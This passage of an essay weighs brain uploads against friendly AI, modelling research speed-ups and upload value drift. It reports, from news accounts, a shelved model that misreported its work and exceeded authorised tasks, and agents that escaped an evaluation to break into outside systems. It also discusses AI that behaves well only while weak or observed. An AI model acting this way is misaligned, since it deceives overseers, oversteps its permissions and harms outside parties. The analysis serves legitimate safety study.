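The last column is the chance of building a powerful AI multiplied by the chance that it isn't friendly. It seems very likely that this risk rises with ability and then falls, because abler people are more likely both to build a powerful AI and to make it friendly, and the ability to build one comes first. Where people now stand on this curve is much less clear, which is a problem for Wei Dai's own proposal. If people are only barely clever enough to build a superintelligence, they may still be on the rising side, where a slightly cleverer team is more dangerous. In that case, his argument supports a very large increase in ability but counts against a small one. It also isn't obvious that a researcher who merely thinks faster belongs further down the table.

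### The joke law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky's chapter includes a joke version, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the lowest IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Taken literally, that would be a fall of about 13 points between 2006 and 2026. Nobody has measured such a decline, but there is a serious claim behind the joke.

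One argument is that computing power can substitute for understanding. In the extreme case, natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an enormous amount of trial and error. More hardware lets builders combine techniques they barely understand and see what works. Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why more hardware would also help them give the resulting AI good goals. If so, building powerful AI will take less and less ability, while giving it good goals will take as much as before, and a gap between the two will eventually open even if there was none at first.

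Hardware could also make the change abrupt. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang", in which computing power keeps doubling for years before anyone manages to write the software for general intelligence. By then, far more hardware will be available than the software needs. Control could then pass from people to machines very quickly, leaving little time to notice that the machines' goals are wrong and try again.

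Twenty years later, the claim has partly held up. In 2006 Yudkowsky feared that the field would develop mature, powerful and widely available techniques that could produce AI but not friendly AI. He singled out neural networks because nobody could see how they reached their decisions. Language models are neural networks, and developers improved them largely by adding chips and data, without understanding them much better. The claim that better hardware doesn't help with goals looks more doubtful, since larger models are also much better at interpreting what people mean.

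Yudkowsky still argued against waiting for uploads. He said that simulating a brain in detail would take a far more powerful computer than an AI would need, and that anyone able to improve an upload would already have to understand intelligence very well. He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747, when building the 747 would be easier. He would have welcomed augmented humans solving the problem, but he thought it reckless to neglect work on friendly AI in the hope that they would arrive in time.

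### Reasons to expect a small gap

Yudkowsky was writing about programmers who would have to specify human values themselves. Much of the writing that language models learn from is about what people want, admire, resent and forbid, and predicting it well requires a good working model of human values. So one part of the work that looked very difficult in 2006 now takes almost no effort beyond making the model capable.

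A system that knows what people value won't necessarily act on those values. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. Developers use further training to connect the knowledge to behaviour, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The tank story still applies to this training. A system that reports honestly and one whose reports only look honest to the checker will earn nearly the same reward, and training can tell them apart only when the checker can.

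Commerce gives another reason for hope. Few firms will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so a developer who wants to sell AI has to work on its behavior as well as its capability. This contradicts the claim that builders put capability first and goals second. But buyers punish only the faults they notice, and a false report that nobody catches loses the seller no sales. Obedience also differs from friendliness as defined earlier. An AI that perfectly obeyed a cruel government would be commercially sound, and the Econlib reply predicts that governments will order AI of this kind.

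The most general reply is that the same research may yield both knowledge of how to build AI and knowledge of how to make it safe. Training on people's ratings is a fair example, because it made language models better at following instructions, which made them both easier to control and more useful. If the two kinds of knowledge always arrived together, the years C and G in the formula would be the same and there would be no gap.

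Coupling can also work against safety. If nobody can learn to make AI safe without learning to make it powerful, cautious researchers can never get ahead, and whatever they publish helps careless ones. People who discussed Wei Dai's post considered asking friendly AI researchers to work only on subjects that would not help anyone build unfriendly AI. Metaethics seemed to qualify, but the theory of how to reason under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows) did not, since any AI could use it. With tight coupling, very few subjects would be harmless. A comment on inklesspen's post suggested that the best hope might then be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level that no rival can override. A singleton made of uploads could hold back dangerous AI everywhere while it spent billions of subjective years on a safe design.

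So coupling might mean that the problem will be solved without separate effort, or that nobody can solve it ahead of time. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether safety improves as fast as capability, and there is now some evidence on this.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for instructions.

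According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. But it sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

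This counts against the more comforting form of coupling. Persistence helps make an agent useful, but in this case the more persistent agent was less controllable. OpenAI knew about both qualities, measured both and employs people to improve both, so it would be a mistake to blame ignorance or neglect. It now has to investigate why one improved while the other got worse.

The episode also gives some support to the opposing view. The tests caught the problem before release, and OpenAI cancelled the launch on the eve of its developer conference. Jain's standard included communicating clearly with users about the work done. That is partly a commercial requirement for a product meant to plan and use software without human help, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes it. OpenAI also thinks it can fix the fault. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI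 Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company intends to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6.

All four accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report, and none gives the rate of deceptive behaviour or the number of tests. A rise from 1% to 2% of tasks and a rise from 1% to 20% would both fit the description. "Deceptive" may cover anything from a deliberate falsehood to a sloppy summary.

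A second set of events is more relevant to the commercial argument. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Digital Trends, they escaped the evaluation and broke into outside accounts while trying to complete their assignment. Asianet Newsable adds that later investigations found unauthorised attempts on systems of the United Nations and the Australian government, and that another agent got past internet filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by introducing monitoring meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes and pausing training of its most advanced models.

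The Hugging Face agents were in an evaluation and the chatbot incident led OpenAI to stop a training run, so neither involved a customer using a finished product. Refusing to sell a badly behaved model protects a company's customers, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model does while the company is still building and testing it. A superintelligence could do its most serious harm during that period.

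### Why present models don't settle the matter

Such incidents are some evidence, since they show that developers with plenty of money and every reason to want obedient systems don't yet get them reliably. But neither these failures nor the good behavior of other models can test the whole argument, because present models differ from a superintelligence in several ways that matter here.

The main difference between an AI in development and a more powerful later one is that people can still overpower the first. Yudkowsky drew attention to this change in discussing Hibbard's machine. During development, programmers can rewrite an AI without its consent, and doing what they want may be its only way to get what it was trained to seek. Later it may have other ways. Good behaviour during development could therefore come from good goals, or from goals that only lead to good behaviour while the AI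 is weak. Programmers would find it even harder to tell which if the AI could recognise a test.

Even a long clean record would give only limited reassurance. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour, she can be 95% confident that the true rate in such situations is below about 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of tests). A system doing a million tasks a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. That is tolerable if each failure wrongly deletes a file, but not if a single failure is irreversible. The 0.3% figure also applies only to situations like the ones she tested. She cannot test what an AI does when it is strong enough to resist correction without letting it become that strong.

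Failures in current models are inconclusive too. Employers have long dealt with workers who exceed their instructions to finish a job, and better training may fix the same fault in software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing an assignment people had given them, so the attack is stronger evidence of badly set limits than of goals hostile to people. Developers may also build superintelligence with methods quite unlike today's, which could make its goals easier or harder to inspect.

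Friendly AI can't be easier to build than unfriendly AI, and the work on goals has turned out to take substantial, continuing effort that making AI more capable doesn't automatically replace. It isn't known whether the gap between the two is two years or fifty. A short delay in AI development might close a two-year gap, whereas a fifty-year gap would be a much stronger reason to want different minds, such as uploads, to do the work, or to allow much more time for it.

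## What happens to the race when uploads do the AI research

Uploads running at a hundred times human speed might do fifty years of research in six months, which would make a fifty-year gap between unfriendly and friendly AI matter less. But other uploads could spend the same six months making AI more powerful.

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, raised this problem in the discussion under inklesspen's 2010 post. He argued that work on uploads doesn't slow down any other kind of AI, and that running an uploaded person fast doesn't produce a friendly AI, because somebody still has to work out how to build one. Uploads could help only by working it out faster than biological people, or perhaps by being cleverer and saner. Their speed could also bring a catastrophe sooner, especially if they weren't any saner.

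Carl Shulman, in the reply mentioned earlier, proposed a singleton made of uploads. Nesov agreed that this would help if its founders could ban other uses of the technology, but he thought such a ban might be impossible once the technology had spread. So they disagreed largely about whether the technology could be controlled. Without that control, safety researchers and everyone else get the same speed, which doesn't obviously improve anyone's chances.

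### The same speed for everyone

A simple model makes the problem clearer, though all its inputs, here and below, are invented. Suppose it takes U years of research at human speed to learn how to make an AI powerful, and F years to learn how to give a powerful AI good goals. Separate teams work on the two problems at the same time. F is larger than U, since work on goals is probably hard and tends to get less money. Once the capability team finishes, there is a dangerous interval of F − U years when people can build an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one.

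If uploads do all the research at s times human speed, the two jobs take U/s and F/s calendar years. F/s is still larger, so the order doesn't change. Sandberg (2018), in a paper on how faster computation affects human values and society, observes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally, because people mostly notice time by seeing things change relative to one another.

But uploads wouldn't speed up elections, wars, the construction of chip factories, or any decision that biological people insisted on making themselves. The dangerous interval would be much shorter in calendar time, but whether that makes it less dangerous depends on what causes the danger.

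Suppose F − U is 20 years, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5% chance in any one year that somebody builds an unfriendly AI. The risk over the whole interval is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 20), or 63%. If uploads do the research at a hundred times human speed, the interval shrinks to about ten weeks. If the hazard depends on calendar time, the risk falls to 1%. If it depends on the amount of research done, the risk stays at 63%, because the uploads still do 20 years of research in those ten weeks.

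Some dangers do depend on calendar time. A company's biological directors might vote to build the AI at their next monthly meeting, or a spy might need several weeks to smuggle out the designs. Other dangers grow with the research itself, because every experiment is a chance to make a fatal mistake, and a rival team of uploads gets just as many subjective years to make one. An upload may also lose patience after waiting fifteen subjective years for the safety team, even though less than two months have passed outside.

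If the hazard depends partly on calendar time and partly on research progress, speeding up the uploads helps only up to a point. If 0.04 of the hazard depends on calendar time and 0.01 on research, a hundredfold speed-up cuts the risk from 63% to 19%. No further speed-up can bring it below 18%, because the research part stays the same however fast the uploads work. AI researchers are the people most likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident, so once they are uploads, much of the hazard probably rises with their speed, and the fall to 1% looks very optimistic.

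Speed also makes the dangerous interval begin sooner. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* reports that a workshop group judged that, all else being equal, earlier machine superintelligence would seem to lower the chance of a good outcome. In the simple model, an earlier date does no harm by itself, but it does if people would have used the time before the interval for something uploads can't hurry, such as negotiating a treaty or winning public support for one. If U is 20 years and the uploads think a hundred times faster than people, diplomats would have about ten weeks instead of twenty years. But everyone would also spend less time exposed to unrelated dangers, such as nuclear war, before a friendly AI could help with them.

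### When researchers have to wait

So far the model assumes that research is pure thought. In practice researchers also wait for programs to run, for equipment to arrive and for experiments to finish. Let f be the share of the work that is thinking, and assume that an upload does only this share faster. The effective speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same law applies to AI research done by uploads. If half the work is thinking and half is waiting, uploads that think a hundred times faster than people speed up the research by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Making them think a million times faster hardly changes the answer, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting.

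Waiting is a serious problem for the scenario in Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, in which someone becomes an upload a week before anyone has AGI and sets out to build it. The essay assumes that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons and that thought would speed up by the same factor. It credits the upload with 1,750 subjective years of work in that week. (It also gives him 6,000 years in a single day, so the figures can't all be right. A factor of a million would make a week about 19,000 years.)

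How fast an upload can think depends on how quickly the computer does the arithmetic, as well as on the speed of signals. The Fudan model of the human brain ran far slower than real time. But suppose this upload does think a million times faster than a person. If a tenth of the work of building AGI is waiting, he can do the whole job at most ten times faster than biological researchers. His week is then worth at most ten of theirs, which is useful but far less than 1,750 years.

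Capability work and safety work may involve different amounts of waiting, which can also change which finishes first. In the table, U is 20 years, F is 50 years, and uploads think a hundred times faster than people. Without uploads, the dangerous interval would last 30 years.

| Share of capability work that is thinking | Share of safety work that is thinking | Capability work takes | Safety work takes | Dangerous interval |
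|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10.1 years | 25.3 years | 15.2 years |
| 50% | 90% | 10.1 years | 5.5 years | None |
| 90% | 90% | 2.2 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 50% | 2.2 years | 25.3 years | 23.1 years |
| 90% | 20% | 2.2 years | 40.1 years | 37.9 years |

If thinking makes up half of capability work and 90% of safety work, uploads let safety work finish more than four years before capability work, even though it would have taken thirty years longer without them. Nobody could build a friendly AI before a powerful one was possible, but whoever built the first powerful AI could already know how to give it good goals. If thinking makes up half of both jobs, uploads halve the dangerous interval between powerful AI becoming possible and people knowing how to make it friendly. If capability work is nearly all thinking and safety work is mostly waiting, uploads lengthen that interval.

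Thinking takes very fast uploads almost no time, so the job with fewer years of waiting finishes first. In the favourable case, safety involves 5 years of waiting (a tenth of 50) and capability involves 10 (half of 20), so safety finishes first. Because the safety job is longer, it can involve a higher share of thinking than capability and still finish second. If capability is half thinking, safety has to be at least 81% thinking to finish first, or at least 91% if the safety job is 100 years instead of 50.

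The model assumes the safety team can finish its work without a powerful AI to study, which may be wrong. Some tests only make sense on a system strong enough to resist correction. Suppose the last 5 of the 50 years of safety research have to wait until a powerful AI is possible. Then even the favourable case has a dangerous interval of about six and a half months. With a hazard of 0.05 a year, the risk over that interval is 2.7% if the hazard applies per calendar year and 22% if it applies per year of research. Uploads could still make the situation much better, but they could no longer remove the interval.

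### Is safety work mostly thinking?

The early writers on friendly AI had good reason to think that uploads would speed up safety research more than capability research. People can work on safety problems, such as how to state a goal exactly, with little equipment, but capability research now depends on very large computers. A three-month training run would still take three months however fast the researcher thinks, and that would be 25 subjective years for an upload thinking a hundred times faster than a person.

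But much of today's safety work needs the same computers. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model, and could not have learned from theory how often they occurred. Developers also have to retrain a model to see whether they have fixed a fault. If safety work continues like this, thinking may make up no more of it than of capability work, which would leave the order unchanged.

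Uploads might improve safety research's position by reducing the time it spends waiting for biological people. Developers need people to rate an AI's answers and look for mistakes in its reports. A fast upload has to wait when biological people do this work, but other uploads could do it as fast as they think. The same ratings make AI more useful, so capability work would benefit too. Early uploads would also be expensive raters. At the estimated $40,000 an hour for one upload at human speed, 1,000 hours of reading would cost $40 million.

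The share of research that consists of thinking isn't fixed, either. An upload who waits 25 subjective years for a training run has time to find a way to avoid the next one, perhaps by proving that an approach can't work or by inventing a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power. Uploads would probably replace experiments with thought wherever they could, both in safety research and in capability research, where a hundred years of careful thought about how to train AI efficiently could be very dangerous.

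In a later discussion, Nesov made the related point that if AI is easy to build, it will probably arrive before uploads do, so uploads can help mainly in worlds where AI is hard. Their effect then depends heavily on why AI is hard. If progress requires many slow experiments, uploads can't speed up capabilities research much, and the safety team has a good chance of catching up. If progress has stalled because nobody has had the right idea, a few fast uploads may have it within weeks. Governments might also have stopped AI development by law, and uploads could then arrive while AI was still quite easy to build.

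### Computers that seem slow

Salamon gave another reason to think speed favours safety. Yudkowsky's joke law of mad science depends on computers getting faster while people stay the same. Uploads would speed up along with their computers, so the law would no longer apply to them. Salamon thought this would also help them keep track of their experimental AI programs. An upload running at a hundred times human speed would have a hundred hours of its own time to notice a problem in a program that runs for an hour.

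Shulman put the argument more carefully in a LessWrong comment. Researchers who think fast compared with their computers have less computing power for each year of thought. If plentiful computing power lets researchers build AI they don't understand well, then the first AI these faster thinkers build is more likely to come from theory, and they are more likely to understand it.

Nesov thought the argument lowered the danger, but he had two doubts about how much. Researchers with slow computers might write a lot of clever code instead of developing a theory, and clever code can produce an unfriendly AI. And people with a deep theory of intelligence may still not care enough about the AI's goals. The second doubt seems more serious, because a good theory of how to make AI powerful would shorten the capability work, and slow computers don't make researchers work on goals.

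The law would also continue for everyone who hadn't been uploaded. Biological developers would still see computers get faster and could keep building AI by trial and error. The uploads would have to finish first, or somebody would have to stop the others. Even for uploads, the law would stop only to the extent that better hardware was used to run them faster. If a company buys ten times as many chips and runs its uploads at the same speed as before, each upload has ten times as much computing power for experiments per subjective year. Much of the recent growth in AI has come from buying more chips, so this isn't a small exception.

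Uploads might compete with AI for chips, though. If an upload at human speed needs 20,000 chips, one at a hundred times human speed would need at least 2 million. All the top-end chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 would then run 20 such uploads, with none left for training AI. In practice, nobody would devote every chip to 20 uploads, and a brain model might not run a hundred times faster however many chips it had. But while chips are scarce, running uploads would leave fewer for building AI by brute force.

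An owner with 2 million chips could also run a hundred copies of an upload at human speed instead of one very fast upload. The copies can write code and analyse experiments in parallel, which is a large part of capability work. A difficult proof may depend on one long chain of ideas, so it would gain more from a single fast thinker. If so, copying favours capability work more than speeding up one upload does, and companies in a hurry to sell a product may prefer copies.

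### Choosing whom to upload

Safety researchers would do better if only they got faster. With U at 20 and F at 50 as before, suppose only they are uploads, running at a hundred times human speed. If 90% of their work is thinking, they finish in five and a half years, while the capability researchers take the full twenty. If only half of it is thinking, they need about 25 years and finish five years too late. Choosing whom to upload can therefore help a lot, but it can't make up for a large amount of waiting.

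If only capability researchers become uploads and half their work is thinking, they finish in about 10 years, while the safety team still needs 50. The dangerous interval grows from 30 years to 40. So leaving uploads to whoever wants them most could be worse than having no uploads.

Both kinds of researcher would have reasons to want the speed. Someone who believes that people will die if her work comes too late would want to think as fast as she could, and someone who fears that a rival will build AGI first might want it just as badly for the sake of his career. They would probably differ in how much speed they could afford. At $40,000 an hour, one upload working 2,000 hours at human speed costs $80 million. AI companies could easily pay for dozens of uploads, but few groups that work only on safety could pay for one.

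Salamon suggested some reasons to hope that uploads would be more careful than the people they came from. They might live indefinitely, which gives them more to lose, and they would already have seen technology change the world completely. An employer could also run the same upload repeatedly from one saved copy, test how she behaves in different circumstances, and give her a narrow role in which her behaviour is predictable. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. Even if they didn't, a safety researcher who passed a test of honesty could still publish a result that makes AI more powerful.

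Wei Dai saw a better opportunity in the race to make the first uploads. A group that tries to build friendly AI directly is at a disadvantage because it has a harder task than its rivals. In a race for uploads, everyone has the same task, so a well-meaning group needs only a small advantage to win. The winners could then think for a long time before doing anything else. He also doubted they would hurry to build AI, since they would already have most of what it could give them.

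Nesov replied that the well-meaning group would still have to get more resources than all the AI projects combined, which he thought unlikely. He suggested that the winners might rush into AI anyway out of "natural stupidity". He seems right about the resources. Wei Dai is right that the race would be fairer, but a small safety group would probably still lose a fair race against companies with far more money. The winners are also less certain to hold back than Wei Dai suggests, because a group that already has most of what AI could give it may still fear that somebody else will build one.

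### AI systems as researchers

AI developers can speed up their research without uploads, and they already use language models to write code and help with experiments for later models. The same formula applies to this work. Even when a model writes a program in a minute, the developer still has to wait for the training run, so having models do most of the programming may speed up the research as a whole only a little.

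Research done by AIs may favour capability over safety more than research done by uploads would. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program faster or solving mathematics problems, and progress on these tasks helps to make AI more powerful. Some safety tasks are also easy to score, such as finding faults deliberately planted in a model. But there is no automatic way to score whether an argument about human values is sound, or whether a safety test has missed an important fault. An uploaded philosopher could at least bring a human education and human judgement to these questions.

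It also matters whether people can trust what the researcher reports. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, could still help improve a chip design, because engineers can build the chip and measure it. It would be much less useful for deciding whether its successor has good goals. Uploads can lie too, but people are used to judging one another's honesty. An AI reliable enough to do safety research could remove much of the need for uploads, since it would be far cheaper to run.

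If AI speeds up capability research before uploads arrive, uploads will enter the race late. Suppose that when they arrive, capability research needs 5 more years at human speed and safety research needs 45. If half of the remaining capability work is thinking, uploads running at a hundred times human speed would finish it in about two and a half years. For safety to finish by then, at least 95% of its remaining work would have to be thinking, compared with 81% in the earlier example.

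## The dangers of uploads themselves and of the later step to AI

All these calculations assume that an uploaded researcher is sane and keeps her old values. Either could be untrue from the start, or become untrue as she spends centuries thinking, editing herself and competing for work. Even if uploads cause no disaster, someone may later build a superintelligent AI that does.

### Flawed copies that can still do a job

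The first useful brain models may be inaccurate. A "proto-upload" is a model that gets something important wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Hanson expected most proto-uploads to go crazy or attempt suicide. That would be terrible for them, but the people running them would notice. A model that writes good software but has no sympathy for anyone would be more dangerous to other people, because its owner would have little reason to switch it off.

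Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that untrustworthy emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage whom engineers have gradually altered to perform better. A business or state that waited for more trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, and the longer the wait, the more likely somebody would be to deploy untrustworthy ones.

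Shulman asks whether the flawed uploads could shorten that wait by helping to develop better ones. Trustworthy uploads could do the work of a human development team perhaps a hundred times faster, given hardware a hundred times better. People would have to watch untrusted uploads for sabotage and escape attempts, which would slow the work because people work at human speed. Shulman argues that the speed-up could still be large.

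Amdahl's law gives an estimate of how much human checking slows the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job takes ten years at human speed and that the flawed uploads think a hundred times faster than people. If human checking makes up 5% of the work, the job takes about seven months. If it makes up 20%, the job takes a little over two years, which may be too long for a company whose rival is already selling the services of flawed uploads.

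People can check whether a program traces neurons correctly or runs faster than before, but it's much harder to check whether a revised model of emotion would produce a kind person. An unsympathetic upload could do the most damage when working on that model, either deliberately or because it doesn't understand what is missing.

### An accurate copy of the wrong person

Even an accurate upload is dangerous, because people are dangerous. *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong essay from late 2023, argues that having human values doesn't guarantee that an upload is safe. Having human desires is quite different from wanting what is good for other humans, which is unusual enough to have its own name, love. The essay rates uploads as safer than an AI that cares only about making paperclips, because most people have a conscience, but it notes that people still need locks and police.

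Police can restrain ordinary people because no criminal is vastly more capable than everyone else. An upload who could think faster, copy himself and raise his own intelligence might become that capable. The essay imagines a race in which a decent upload reaches an IQ of 1,000 but someone with Stalin's morals reaches 10,000, leaving the decent upload and everyone else helpless. The winner would not be satisfied with a virtual palace, since dictators want power over other people and rarely feel safe enough to retire. The essay concludes that uploading without friendly AI is more dangerous than AI without uploading, and that people need friendly AI to make uploading safe, rather than the other way round.

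That conclusion seems too strong. The race to an IQ of 10,000 requires uploads to improve themselves easily, but a brain is hard to edit. The essay also compares uploads with an ideal AI that has no selfish desires. Nobody knows how to build one, and the real alternative may be an AI with goals that nobody chose. The essay's historical evidence is weak too, because ruthless people are more likely to become autocrats, as it partly acknowledges. But it's right that nobody has seen how an ordinary decent person behaves with powers like these.

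Uploading more people makes an attempt to seize power more likely but less likely to succeed, provided that nobody gets far ahead of the rest in speed or ability. Suppose that 1% of carefully chosen candidates would try to seize power if they saw a chance. A group of 25 uploads would have a 22% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 would have a 63% chance. The larger group would also have more people to stop an attempt.

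### Editing minds and breeding them

An upload who starts out decent could also change her own values. She might begin by turning off tiredness, then boredom, then the grief that keeps her from working. Drugs can already change people's motives temporarily, though unpredictably, and software would give her access to every part of her brain. Each edit may seem sensible to her, but the earlier edits will have shaped her judgment, and she may end up with values she would have rejected at the start.

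Raising intelligence is harder, since nobody knows which changes to make. Experimenters could use evolutionary search, altering copies at random and keeping the best performers in each round. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so the search would produce many damaged copies for each improved one. The experimenters would select copies by test scores and couldn't see how the values of the copies they kept were changing.

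Small risks add up over many rounds. Suppose each round raises scores by 3% and has a 2% chance of corrupting the upload's values. After 50 rounds, scores are more than four times as high, and there is a 64% chance that the values have gone wrong somewhere along the way. If tests catch nine corruptions out of ten and the experimenters discard those versions, the chance falls to about 10%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that corrupted uploads don't learn to hide it. A clever one might.)

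Long intervals between rounds would help, because the improved uploads could use the time to find a safer way of improving themselves. They could also stop after a modest gain and use their extra intelligence to design a friendly AI from scratch. Either plan works only if everyone able to run such a search holds back. That is easier to arrange if the technology has one owner or is strictly regulated, but a single owner would then have the sort of power that *3. Uploading* warns about.

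The people involved may not be cautious. Early scanning will destroy the brain and may fail, so the first volunteers are likely to be unusually willing to take risks, unless the scans come from the preserved brains of people who have already died. Anyone who then runs an evolutionary search on herself must accept making hundreds of broken versions of her own mind. Many people who are keen on uploading today also worry about AI safety, but once uploading is a business, most of those involved will probably come to it for other reasons.

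One advantage of evolutionary search over an AI that rewrites its own code is that it leaves time for monitoring. To learn whether an altered brain is smarter, experimenters have to let it work on hard problems, perhaps for months of subjective time. Other uploads running at the same speed would have those months to watch it.

### Falling wages and the copies that multiply

Hanson used an economic argument to explain how values can also change without anybody editing a mind. Suppose an uploaded worker doesn't mind whether there are more of her. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. A lender pays for the computer, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. Uploads who think like this keep making copies until wages fall to the least they will accept. A few such uploads are enough, because each can supply as many workers as the market will take. Wages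 in each trade end up close to the lowest that any one capable upload will work for, and a large share of the workers are copies of that upload.

The population therefore fills with people who will work hard for very little and value life even when it is difficult. Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable candidates with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. They might even try drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved copy until something worked. Hanson did not recommend this, and suspected the natural variety of human values would make it unnecessary.

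He expected selection over many generations to favour uploads whose choices earned the best long-term return for their line of copies, rather than those who copied themselves as much as possible. Uploads who copied themselves too freely would run out of money, and those who were reluctant to copy would become a small minority. Selection would also favour uploads who gave up any "frills" that didn't make them more productive and who were relaxed about death. Some would mind losing a copy about as much as people mind forgetting a drunken party, so they could take profitable gambles that others refused.

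Shulman's 2010 paper describes how competition might go further. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. Firms would also experiment with changes to the brain software. If a change raised both output and the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt it. He cites Bostrom's fear that such competition would remove most of the happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future.

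Hanson was more optimistic about much the same process. He expected total wealth to grow, so biological people who owned shares could stop working and still get richer, and the poor uploads would be people who preferred many poor copies to one rich one. He also didn't expect uploads to revolt if they lived and traded with everyone else. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. The comparison is weaker if uploads can double their numbers in a month and think a hundred times faster than biological people. But he and Bostrom disagree mostly about whether a world full of contented, frugal, hard-working copies would be bad, and less about what competition selects for.

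None of this can begin while uploads are expensive. Running one is estimated to cost $40,000 an hour, which would have to fall a thousandfold before a copy working at human speed could cover its costs by earning $40 an hour. The first uploads would therefore probably work for governments and very rich companies, and there might be some years to make rules before wages started to fall.

### Choosing, testing and resetting

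People who favour uploads reply that these dangers are at least foreseeable and each has a remedy. A project can choose its subjects carefully, test a new upload thoroughly before running it at high speed, reset it to a saved state before its values drift, and ban self-modification until one authority controls the technology. Nobody has an equally clear list of dangers and remedies for friendly AI, and the worst mistake there may be one nobody has thought of.

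Choosing carefully whom to upload helps a lot, but whoever pays for the project makes the choice. That might be a lender who wants someone who will repay, or an army that wants someone who will obey. Even a committee that sincerely wants to choose well can judge candidates only by how they behaved as humans, before they are uploaded.

People testing an upload have to choose between watching it closely and learning about long-term effects quickly. If the upload runs at human speed, people can follow what it does, but they need ten years to learn what ten years of life as an upload does to it. At a hundred times human speed, they can find out in five weeks, but a supervisor who goes home for sixteen hours leaves the upload alone for more than two months of its own time. The project could cut the upload off from the outside world during the test, but Hanson thought that an upload isolated in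 this way would probably go crazy, which would spoil the test.

Resetting limits drift directly. In Shulman's version, the copies agree to deletion after a limited time, and the project replaces them with fresh copies of the same saved state, which has already passed every test. If each copy lasts for one subjective month at a hundred times human speed, the project replaces it about every seven hours. This would suit guards and clerks, but it suits researchers much less, because someone working on a fifty-year problem can't start again every month. She could leave notes for her successor, but they would carry over some of her changed opinions along with her results. Resetting also can't repair a fault in the saved state, since every fresh copy inherits it.

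In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests a safeguard for uploads that need to become cleverer. The project gives each enhancement to a few uploads first. A panel of their unenhanced peers then studies them, and the other uploads receive the enhancement only if the panel finds no corruption. Corrupted uploads get no further enhancements and no say in important decisions. With 50 small steps and a year of observation for each, the process would take 50 subjective years, or six months of calendar time if the uploads ran at 100 times human speed.

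Bostrom also warns that the panel can check its tests only on minds like those it already knows, but has to use them on cleverer ones, and that a clever upload might behave well only while the panel is watching. He would keep some unmodified uploads on the panel throughout, with the power to undo earlier steps. These precautions take time, so a project in a close race might skip them.

Experimenting on uploads to make them safe also raises moral problems. A commenter on *3. Uploading* proposes editing and monitoring an upload until it is safer than any AI, and calls this dystopian but acceptable if humanity's survival depends on it. Bostrom points out that scruples about such experiments could increase the danger. Researchers might enhance uploads to dangerous levels before anyone had learned to test or adjust their goals, or the lead might pass to a country with fewer scruples.

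### Bostrom's three advantages

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether to promote uploads as a safer route than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the three possible advantages he discusses. People might understand the abilities of uploads better than those of AI, uploads would inherit human values, and the takeoff, the climb from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it, might be slower. He has doubts about all three.

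People know more about human abilities than about those of a new kind of AI, but that knowledge concerns ordinary minds and doesn't show how a mind will respond to enhancement. Bostrom adds that careful designers could make an AI understandable from the start, including how it would change. That may be possible, but the developers of today's language models haven't done it, so uploads still seem to have some advantage here.

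His doubt about values is more serious. A copy may need to be more accurate to keep someone's values than to do useful work, so the project could profit from an upload's work before it could trust the upload. Even a perfect copy of an exceptionally good person might behave unpredictably after she became superhumanly intelligent and had a chance to rule the world. Bostrom accepts that her motives would at least be more human than those of an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, but he says that how reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature.

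The takeoff might be slower because uploads use computers inefficiently, which leaves less spare capacity for a sudden expansion. An AI might also use all the available computing power for one giant intellect, while uploads would mostly gain in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff gives people more time to correct mistakes. But it also makes several rival powers more likely to survive the takeoff, and Bostrom is very doubtful that this would be good.

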